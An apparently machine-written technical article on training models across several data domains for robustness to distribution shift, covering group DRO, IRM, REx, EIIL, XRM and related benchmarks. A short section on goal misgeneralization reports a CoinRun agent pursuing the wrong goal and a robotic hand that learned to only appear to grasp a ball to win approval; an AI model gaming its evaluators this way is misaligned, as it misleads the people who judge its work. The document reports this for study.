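# Combining training signals from several distributions for robustness to distribution shift

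## Training on several distributions and testing on a new one

Cross-distribution aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, so that it also works on a source it wasn't trained on. These methods compute a separate signal for each source, usually the model's average error there, and combine the signals to favour patterns that hold in all the sources. Ordinary training instead merges all the data and trains on the mixture.

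*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the failure that motivates this work with photographs of cows in different places. A commercial image tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another waterside picture, its labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

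Because a few photographs are weak evidence, the same researchers measured the effect on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A camera trap stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes. They trained an image classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The background evidently caused some of the errors, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than twice the rate at the original ones, and cropping presumably doesn't remove differences in lighting and viewing angle. The classifier dates from 2018, but the dataset is still in use. *WildIng*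 (2026), which presents a model for recognizing wildlife across regions, uses it as one of two test beds.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation through a thought experiment. If most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, a network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The beach photographs are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, though later papers tend to combine the two into one account.

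### Domains, risks and kinds of shift

A domain, also called an "environment" or "group", is one of the distributions that the data come from. If $X$ is the input (a picture) and $Y$ is the label (the species), each domain $e$ has its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$. The target domain is the unseen domain on which someone will use the trained model.

The risk of a model on one domain is its expected loss there:

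$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e(X,Y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction $f_\theta(x)$ departs from the true label $y$. The full distribution is unavailable, so in practice one averages the loss over a sample. Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the examples from all domains, ignoring which domain each came from. With $n_e$ examples from domain $e$ and $N$ in total, that average is $\sum_e (n_e/N)\,\hat R_e(\theta)$, where $\hat R_e$ is the estimate of $R_e$ from the sample. A hospital that supplies 9,000 of 10,000 scans therefore gets 90% of the weight.

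Two domains can differ in two ways, because a joint distribution factors into $P(X)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$, how the label depends on the input. Under covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that learns to recognize chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings, where the same labels apply. Under concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Both shifts can happen at once. Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that many methods assume covariate shift alone. That assumption looks poor for some kinds of data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* reports that 80% of 169 pairings of a training domain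 with a target domain, all in tabular data, suffered mainly from concept shift.

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training domains but whose relation to the label changes in others. A green background is the standard example. An invariant predictor is a model that relies only on relations between input and label that are the same in every domain. Formally, it predicts from a summary $\Phi(X)$ of the input for which $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ does not depend on the domain $e$. An invariant predictor is useful only if it also has low risk. As Arjovsky and colleagues note, a model that ignores its input and always outputs the same guess is perfectly invariant, but it is nearly worthless.

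These definitions also explain why it can help to keep the domains separate. In a hypothetical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Merging two collections of equal size leaves only the average, 85%, and removes that evidence. Researchers routinely destroy this kind of evidence. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, shuffled digits collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers.

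### Which targets a method can protect against

To ask for good performance on an unseen domain is to ask for something that no sample can measure. The common formulation is to name a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible target domains, the perturbation set, and judge a model by its risk on the worst of them:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(\theta)$$

"OOD" stands for "out of distribution". The difficulty is in choosing $\mathcal{F}$, because it cannot contain every possible domain. Krueger and colleagues state this without proof, but the argument is short for a yes-or-no label. For any model and any target domain, there is a second possible target with the same inputs and every label reversed. Every prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other, so the model's two error rates add up to 100% and cannot both be below 50%. Training data from other domains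 can favour one of these targets only under some assumption about how those domains relate to the target.

Even without concept shift, when $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every domain, the training data don't determine it for target inputs unlike any in the training domains. Extending it to those inputs requires an assumption about its form, for example that it is simple.

Every aggregation rule, meaning the way a training method combines several per-domain signals into one update or one model, assumes something about how the target may differ from the training domains. Pooled training assumes that the target resembles the merged data. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the risk on the worst training domain, covers any mixture of the training domains but no other targets. Risk extrapolation (REx), which lowers the training risks and pushes them towards equality,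 suits a target that differs in the same directions as the training domains differ from one another, but by more. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which seeks features on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain at once, makes a causal assumption that the inputs may change almost arbitrarily but the expected label given its direct causes does not. Users of these methods seldom test the relevant assumption, and *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* makes this criticism of existing algorithms in general.

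The problem is easier when some data from the target domain are available, because they make it possible to correct for the shift directly. Researchers usually call this case domain adaptation, and call the case with no target data, labelled or unlabelled, domain generalization or out-of-distribution generalization. Beery and colleagues, however, describe recognition at a new camera location as an instance of domain adaptation, although their classifier trains on no pictures from the test locations. Importance reweighting, a classic way to use target data, multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the training domain. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled target pictures are enough to estimate it, but it cannot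 be estimated without any target data.

### The name, and the worry about goals

The term "cross-distribution aggregation" comes from *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Its chapter on distribution shift separates interventions on the data, such as adding adversarial examples to the training set, from "algorithmic interventions", which steer the optimization itself. Cross-distribution aggregation is one of the survey's two algorithmic interventions, and the other fine-tunes a model using what is known about low-loss paths between trained networks. Under cross-distribution aggregation, the survey covers ERM as background, then DRO, IRM and REx.

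The motivation is a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent under distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal. The survey's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is at the end of the level. When the experimenters move it, the agent often runs skilfully to the end of the level and leaves the coin behind, even though the reward was correct throughout. An agent that stumbled about in unfamiliar levels would instead have lost its capability, which is generally less alarming.

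The end of the level corresponds to the grass in the cow example. Ji and colleagues call the spurious-feature case a simplistic example, and a classifier that relies on the background has no goal of the kind that would worry alignment researchers. They fear the same ambiguity in systems that learn from human feedback. Doing what people want and doing what wins their approval can earn identical rewards in training, in which case the reward doesn't determine which of the two the system learns. In one experiment that Ji and colleagues cite, a robotic hand learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Liu and colleagues similarly treat inner alignment (whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained for) under the heading of spurious correlation.

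Aggregation can help with this only if the two goals lead to different risks in at least some training domains. If the coin lies at the end of every training level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end have equal risk in each level, so no method of combining those risks can favor one agent over the other. The training data must include some levels where the coin is not at the end, and such levels must be more common in some domains than in others.

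### Colored MNIST

Papers in this literature repeatedly use Colored MNIST, a test case where the right answer is known by construction. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from the grey MNIST digits. They first give each image a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, then flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They copy the final label into a colour code and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test domain. They colour images with code 1 red and images with code 0 green.

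Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in training, and 10% of the time at test. Because the colour copies the label after the noise has gone in, it carries information about the label that the digit cannot. The error rates of two fixed rules follow by arithmetic, before anyone trains anything:

| Domain | Error of a rule that reads only colour | Error of a rule that reads only the digit |
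|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 20% | 25% |
| Second training domain | 10% | 25% |
| Test domain | 90% | 25% |

This example of concept shift is simple enough to compute by hand. If the two labels are equally common, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 92% in the first training domain, 96% in the second and 25% at test. For a 7 of unknown colour, the probability is 75% in all three domains.

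On the training domains, the colour rule has a lower error than the digit rule, both on average and in the worse of the two domains (20% against 25%). The digit becomes the better choice only if the perturbation set extends far enough beyond the training domains to include the reversal. Ji and colleagues write that minimizing the average loss lets a model learn the relation that is invariant across distributions, but the table is a counterexample, since the colour rule has the lower average. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its error changes between domains, from 20% to 10%, while the digit's stays the same. The example doesn't show whether real target distributions ever shift this much.

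### The order of work

Applying these methods involves four decisions, and the camera-trap study illustrates most of them. The first is how to define the domains. Beery and colleagues treated each camera location as a domain, though they could have split the data by season or camera model. The second is the aggregation rule, which in their case was plain pooled training. The third is how to set the strength of any penalty and decide when to stop training without looking at the target. They set aside one extra location for this. The fourth is how to test on domains that played no part in the earlier decisions, and they used nine such locations. A careless choice in any of the four can cancel a clever rule's advantage over pooling the data. The choice of domains comes first because every rule depends on what differs between them.

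## Choosing the training domains and finding what differs between them

Any recorded fact about where an example came from can define a domain. Researchers split data by site (a hospital or a US state), period, measuring instrument, annotator, style (photographs or paintings), or difficulty (of problems for a language model, for example). In a useful split, the spurious feature's relation to the label must differ between domains, while the relation the model should learn stays the same.

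Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, expressed both requirements through conditional entropy. $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $A$ is known, and it equals the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach from $A$. With $X_v$ for the wanted features, $X_s$ for a spurious one and $E$ for the domain, their conditions for a fixed split are:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,E)=H(Y\mid X_v),\qquad H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,E)>0$$

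Knowing the domain must add no information about the label when the wanted features are known, but must add some when only the spurious feature is known. Colored MNIST meets both conditions. If its two training domains are equally large, the digit leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not the domain is known. Colour leaves 0.610 bits when the domain is unknown and 0.595 when it is known. A small sample could easily hide this difference of just over 0.01 bits.

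### Features that never vary, and splits that vary too much

Suppose colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains. The colour rule would then have a 15% error in each, and the digit rule 25%. The colour rule has the lower error both on average and in the worse domain, so pooled training and group DRO would both select it. Its risk is the same in both domains, so REx would not penalise it. The best prediction from colour is also the same in both, so colour meets IRM's requirement. A cleverer training method wouldn't help, because the same data could come from a world in which colour really does determine the label, with 15% noise.

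Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for their own training method: if a spurious feature is stable under every available split, using it lowers the loss and incurs no penalty. Adding more domains of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If ten hospitals all X-ray their sickest patients with a portable machine, the traces of that machine predict illness in all ten. (How many domains a rule needs when they do differ is a separate question.)

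A split can also make the relation one wants to keep vary between domains. If two radiologists use different thresholds for calling a finding abnormal, splitting the data by radiologist makes genuine signs of disease look unstable. The same can happen when the domain variable is a direct cause or effect of the label, such as whether the patient later had surgery. Lin and colleagues advise choosing variables that are linked to the label only through the wanted features, or not at all.

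Even a split that looks sensible may improve robustness only a little. Lin and colleagues predicted the prices of houses built between 1950 and 2000 from data on houses built between 1900 and 1950. They normalized prices within each year of construction, which presumably removes most of the direct link between year and price. IRM with one domain per decade had a mean squared error of 0.446, against 0.476 for pooled training, but did slightly worse than pooling on the worst test period. Their own method, ZIN, learns how to group the years during training and had an error of 0.334. The methods also differ in other ways, so the grouping may not explain the whole gain.

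### Diagnosing the shift

The simplest way to find differences between domains is to train a model on each one and test it on all of them. The results form a square table, with scores on new data from the training domain along the diagonal. The training sets should be the same size, because otherwise a domain can look like a poor source only because it has less data.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, built such a table from three public collections of retinal photographs, which differed somewhat in size. They trained five standard image networks on each collection and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). The mean AUC was 0.913 on the collection a network was trained on and 0.702 on the others.

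On a fourth collection, G1020, networks trained on the other collections had AUCs between 0.492 and 0.502, and networks trained on G1020 itself were also close to chance. The problem is therefore probably in G1020's labels or images, not in how it differs from the rest. Without the diagonal, which gives the result for training and testing on the same collection, the low AUCs would look like a severe shift.

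A model trained on another domain's data sometimes beats one trained on the target domain's own data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training cases from each. For hospital 73, training on hospital 199's data instead of its own raised AUC by 0.06. For hospital 338, training on hospital 199's data instead of its own lowered AUC by 0.04. The pattern was similar across types of model, so a model that takes little compute to train can probably supply a first version of the table.

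The next step is to find out how much of a drop comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* uses a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which compares two domains on the inputs they have in common. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the input densities in domains $P$ and $Q$, the shared distribution $S$ has a density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is large only where both are. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when labels follow domain $P$, and $r_Q(x)$ the same for $Q$. The drop then splits exactly:

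$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

The middle term measures concept shift because it changes only the relation between inputs and labels. The outer terms change only the inputs.

A classifier trained to predict which domain an input came from can replace direct density estimation. If the two samples are the same size, weighting each example from $P$ by the predicted probability that it came from $Q$, and each example from $Q$ by the predicted probability that it came from $P$, makes both samples approximate $S$. The comparison needs labelled data from both domains, so it can be made between training domains but not with an unseen target. Where the domains don't overlap, the outer terms include any change in the relation between inputs and labels.

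WhyShift, the benchmark in the same paper, covers five tabular datasets drawn from the US census and from traffic records. The paper reports results for 22 methods in more than 86,000 model configurations, and decomposes the performance drops of the best XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 domain pairs with a drop of more than 8 percentage points. (The 80% figure comes from the paper's introduction.) Concept shift accounted for all of a 16.1-point drop between taxi rides in New York and Bogotá, but only 13% of a 6.4-point drop between New York insurance data from 2010 and 2017.

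These results concern tables with few columns, and the researchers suspect that missing features cause much of the concept shift. One of their case studies, which compared California and Puerto Rico, supports this. To find where the relation between inputs and income differed, they fitted an income model to each place on the shared inputs, then fitted a shallow decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The difference was large for college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. The researchers guessed that language mattered and added an English proficiency column, which cut the accuracy drop from roughly 10 points to 2. Adding the same column did not significantly change the drop between California and South Dakota.

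The researchers expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains what a person needs to label it. Later evidence is indirect. Rahman and colleagues reduced the AUC drop from 0.211 to 0.155 by matching each image's colour statistics to a reference, so differences in appearance explain at least part of the drop. The rest could come from labelling, the patients, or differences in appearance that colour matching does not remove.

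Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell hospitals apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. This distance correlated with the change in AUC at only −0.30, and including the labels made no difference. Simple demographic comparisons predicted the change no better than chance. *dashi* (2026), a Python library, automates both mapping the distances between sources and cross-testing models.

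### Working without domain labels

Often nobody recorded where the examples came from, and it is tempting to let an algorithm work out the domains from inputs and labels alone. Lin and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Their example has two yes-or-no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which make their errors independently given the label. Two different processes generate the data:

| Agreement with the label | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Merged, equal sizes |
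|---|---|---|---|
| Process A: $X_1$ (invariant) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process A: $X_2$ (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process B: $X_1$ (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process B: $X_2$ (invariant) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The merged data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only those data must choose the same feature in both, and that choice will be wrong in at least one. Domain labels would immediately reveal the unstable feature. By the general theorem, every such merged distribution could also have come from another process with different invariant features. Methods that infer domains must therefore rely on an assumption that does not come from the merged data.

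Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, assumes that an ordinary model will rely on the spurious feature. EIIL first trains a reference model on the pooled data. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the next stage, in which an optimizer gives each example a probability of belonging to one of two domains and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's violation of invariance. Finally, EIIL trains an invariant learner such as IRM on the inferred domains.

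This split makes whichever feature the reference model relies on, colour or the digit, look unstable. Lin and colleagues tested both cases. On Colored MNIST, which follows process A, EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy, about the same as IRM with the true domains. On a variant that follows process B, where colour is the invariant feature, EIIL reached 17.8%, while pooled training reached 80.1%. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that EIIL also fails when fewer than 10% of the labels are noisy, because shape then predicts better than colour in training. Pooling works well in that case.

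There is also a practical problem with the reference model. If it trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions to the spurious pattern, and its errors no longer reveal them. Earlier methods chose the stopping point with validation data that had domain labels, which are what the user lacks. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, proposed cross-risk minimization (XRM) to avoid this. It works as follows:

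1. Divide the training data at random between two networks. Each example is then "held in" for one network and "held out" for the other.
2. Train each network on its own half, giving the classes equal weight.
3. During training, compare each label with the prediction of the network that has not trained on that example. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction with probability $(p-1/n)\,n/(n-1)$, where $p$ is the network's confidence and $n$ the number of classes. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time.
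4. Repeat this for several hyperparameter settings and keep the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end.
5. Put an example in one domain if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other domain if both get it right. The same test sorts the validation data.
6. Train an aggregation rule, such as group DRO, on the original labels and the new domains.

The assumption is that spurious features are easier and faster to learn than the wanted ones. In the Waterbirds dataset, which places pictures of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, the confident mistakes are mostly on land birds on water and waterbirds on land. Changing the labels of these pictures makes the background an even better predictor, so both networks rely on it more. Because each network makes its predictions on examples it hasn't trained on, it can't get the exceptions right by memorizing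 their labels.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a label and an attribute such as background. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, no domain labels | 70.4% | 63.3% | 70.7% |
| EIIL, no domain labels | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% |
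| EIIL, domain labels for validation only | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| XRM with group DRO, no domain labels | 86.1% | 88.5% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO, human domain labels | 88.0% | 88.7% | 75.3% |

The EIIL figures come from earlier papers, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the gap is large. Without domain labels for tuning, EIIL did worse than pooling on all three datasets. BAM, a competing method, does about as well as XRM, averaging 79.8% over these three datasets and a fourth, CivilComments, compared with 79.4% for XRM.

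On Colored MNIST, group DRO reached 69.5% accuracy with XRM's domains and 10.2% with the human ones. In both human domains, colour predicts the label better than the digit does. XRM isolates the examples whose colour contradicts the label, where the colour rule is always wrong and the digit rule has a 25% error. The digit rule therefore has the lower worst-domain error, which is what group DRO minimises.

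Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that XRM is still subject to the impossibility result. In their variants of Colored MNIST, XRM works when the invariant feature is the harder one to learn, and pooled training works when that feature is the easier one. The merged training data don't show which case applies.

A safer option is to use whatever metadata exist. ZIN learns to sort examples into domains from such variables, subject to the conditions above. Lin and colleagues tested it by training models to recognize smiles in a sample of CelebA portraits in which smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. Pooled training had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN, without access to gender, had 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute (whether the person looked young), 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with domains based on gender had 75.0%. One uninformative variable evidently adds nothing,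 but several variables loosely related to gender can recover much of the accuracy gained by using gender itself.

### When an added source hurts

More sources give a rule more variation to use, but merging them can create a spurious correlation that none of them had alone. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images, and nine diagnostic labels. For every ordered pair of collections and every label, they compared a network trained on the first collection with one trained on both. They tested both networks on both collections and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: diseased and healthy patients at each hospital.

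Adding training data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test data included that hospital. With the total number of training images held fixed, the share rose to 51%.

Their explanation is that disease rates differ. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so the hospital predicts the disease in the merged data. Networks can easily recognize the hospital. One trained to do so saw only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels from each image and identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others. That is good evidence of a shortcut, but worst-group accuracy also depends on the model's cut-off, so adding a hospital with little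 disease could lower accuracy for diseased patients even in a model that ignores the hospital.

One remedy is to discard images until the disease rates match. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but it also beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

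Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, found a larger effect in a more extreme design. They added abnormal cases from two outside collections to a Canadian breast-screening dataset that has few suspicious cases. The AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. A classifier trained on the same frozen image features could identify the source dataset almost perfectly.

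The researchers blame the differences between the datasets. But every outside image was abnormal, so a model could predict the label from the image's origin, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effects of different equipment and patients. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, and training more of the network might give different results.

Those two studies tested on hospitals that were in the training data. Rahman and colleagues instead trained on two retinal collections and tested on a third, unseen one. The mean AUC was 0.695, slightly below the 0.702 from training on one collection. All three studies trained their networks on merged data, so the results show that pooling can hurt performance, but not whether a rule that uses the domain labels would avoid this.

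The table of cross-domain tests gives some guidance on which sources to add. In the intensive-care study, the performance of a model trained on one hospital and tested on another had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the first hospital's data to the second's. Shen and colleagues also chose sources by their classifier-based distance. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised hospital 199's AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. But adding the closest three also reduced accuracy for the worst-off group of patients there from 75% to 50%, probably because the samples were small.

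### Signs of a bad split

Some problems can be found before training, first by counting how often each label occurs in each domain. If a source supplies mostly one class, a model can predict most of that source's labels just by recognizing the source. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends collecting data so that possible confounders vary within every class. Where that is impossible, *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), a study of pathology models, offers a way to measure the harm. A model is trained with each institution supplying a single class, then tested with the pairing reversed. It will do badly if it relies on the institution.

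Each suspected shortcut should also have its own table showing how often it agrees with the label in each domain. If the rates are nearly equal, splitting the data this way cannot reveal the shortcut, no matter how many domains there are.

A classifier trained to tell the domains apart helps show how much their inputs differ. If it does no better than chance, the inputs probably don't differ much, and the domains are little more than random subsets unless the relation between inputs and labels differs. If it is almost always right, the domains barely overlap, and an estimate of concept shift depends on the few inputs they share. The documentation for *dashi* therefore recommends checking the overlap before pooling.

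Splits that depend on the label, including those based on a model's errors, as in EIIL and XRM, need particular care and are worth comparing with a split based on metadata alone. If the two splits suggest that different features are stable, choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose.

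## Averaging the domains or training for the worst one

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted average of the domain risks, $\sum_e w_e\hat R_e(\theta)$, with weights that add up to 1. Pooling the data weights each domain by its share of the examples, $w_e=n_e/N$. Equal weights make more sense when domain sizes only reflect who happened to collect more data. With 9,000 scans from one hospital and 1,000 from another, equal weights make each scan from the smaller hospital count nine times as much as one from the larger. This makes the estimate noisier: if per-scan losses have the same variance in both hospitals, the equally weighted average of all 10,000 is only as precise as a plain average of 3,600.

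### Weighting by label noise

Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, argue that a single weight per domain combines separate decisions. The loss weight depends on how far to trust a domain's data, and the sampling weight depends on how many of its examples to put in each training batch.

They derive the loss weights for linear regression in which the relation $y=\theta^\top x+\varepsilon$ has the same $\theta$ in every domain, but the noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depends on the domain $e$. A theorem from 1935 shows that the most precise linear unbiased estimate of $\theta$ minimizes the sum of squared errors, with each example's squared error multiplied by $1/\sigma_e^2$.

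The effect is easy to compute for a model whose only parameter is a mean, estimated from $n$ measurements in each of two domains. If the noise variances are 1 and 20, as in one of the paper's experiments, the pooled average has a variance of $5.25/n$. Averaging only the less noisy domain gives a lower variance, $1/n$. Using both domains and weighting each measurement by the inverse of its domain's noise variance, $1/\sigma_e^2$, gives $0.95/n$.

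In practice nobody knows the noise variances. The standard procedure, feasible generalized least squares, fits an unweighted model, uses the mean squared residual in each domain to estimate its noise variance, and fits again with the resulting weights. This fails when the model has more parameters than there are examples, because the model can then fit every label exactly, including the noise, which leaves the residuals at zero and the weights undefined. Salmani and colleagues therefore estimate the variances from examples that the model hasn't trained on. When training passes over the data only once, as it roughly does for large language models, the loss on each example just before the model trains on it can also be used to estimate the variances.

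Sampling weights reduce the randomness of each update without changing the objective. The best number of examples to draw from a domain is proportional to its weight in the objective times the standard deviation of its gradients, so a domain full of near-duplicates needs few.

The experiments are small. Salmani and colleagues split MNIST at random into two halves, flipped 20% of the labels in one half, and trained a network with one hidden layer. Their version of loss weighting for general models beat uniform weights, while adjusting the sampling made no useful difference. In one of two linear-regression experiments, the theoretically optimal weights did poorly, which they blame on a learning rate that left training far from convergence.

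The theory also assumes that the relation is the same in every domain. If a domain has large residuals because its labels follow a different relation, this procedure gives less weight to the domain that shows where the model fails.

### Group DRO

Group DRO gives more weight to domains with high loss. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_e q_e R_e(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_e R_e(\theta),$$

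where $q$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The left side asks for the lowest risk on the worst possible mixture of the training domains. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. Protecting against every mixture therefore only requires attention to the worst single domain.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for neural networks with an algorithm that alternates two updates. It multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

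$$q_e\leftarrow\frac{q_e\,e^{\eta \hat R_e(\theta)}}{\sum_{j}q_{j}\,e^{\eta \hat R_{j}(\theta)}}$$

It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, with each domain's gradient multiplied by its new weight. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. (The actual algorithm works from small random samples, so it updates the weights from noisy estimates of the losses.)

Suppose three domains have equal weights and losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and $\eta=1$. The exponentials are 1.22, 1.49 and 2.46, which add up to 5.17. Dividing by that sum gives new weights of about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48. If the losses stayed the same, the third domain's weight would be 0.62 after two updates and 0.99 after ten, but its loss normally falls as its weight grows. At a solution, only the domains tied for the highest loss have any weight.

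An older algorithm switched to whichever domain currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their method shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The extra computation changes the running time by less than 5%.

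If the losses are convex, some fixed set of weights, used in place of the changing ones, has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

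### Waterbirds and the need for regularization

The best-known test of group DRO is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built for the purpose. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images belong to the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land. All four groups occur in training, so the benchmark measures robustness to a change in the groups' proportions, not performance in an unseen domain.

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, in three ways. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

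| Training | Pooled, training images | Pooled, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until convergence | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With standard training, both networks fit every training image. The average loss and the worst-group loss are then both close to zero, so group DRO has almost no difference between groups to correct. But a network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognize others. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on the CelebA portraits, and group DRO was only 0.7 points ahead on the MultiNLI sentence pairs (66.4% to 65.7%).

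Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on the network's squared weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0, so the network could no longer fit all the training data. With pooled training, it fit the rare group poorly because that group contributes little to the average loss, and worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so the network still fit the rare group nearly as well as before. The penalty also made memorizing harder, so more of that accuracy carried over to new images. Stopping training early had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, the strong penalty did not help, but with early stopping group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, against 66.0% for pooling.

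Average accuracy fell modestly. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's average went from 97.4% to 96.6% with the strong penalty and to 93.2% with early stopping.

Small groups overfit more even with the penalty. The gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_e}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, with $C$ chosen on validation data. At $C=2$, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.06 to the loss of a group of 1,000. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

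### How much balanced data can achieve

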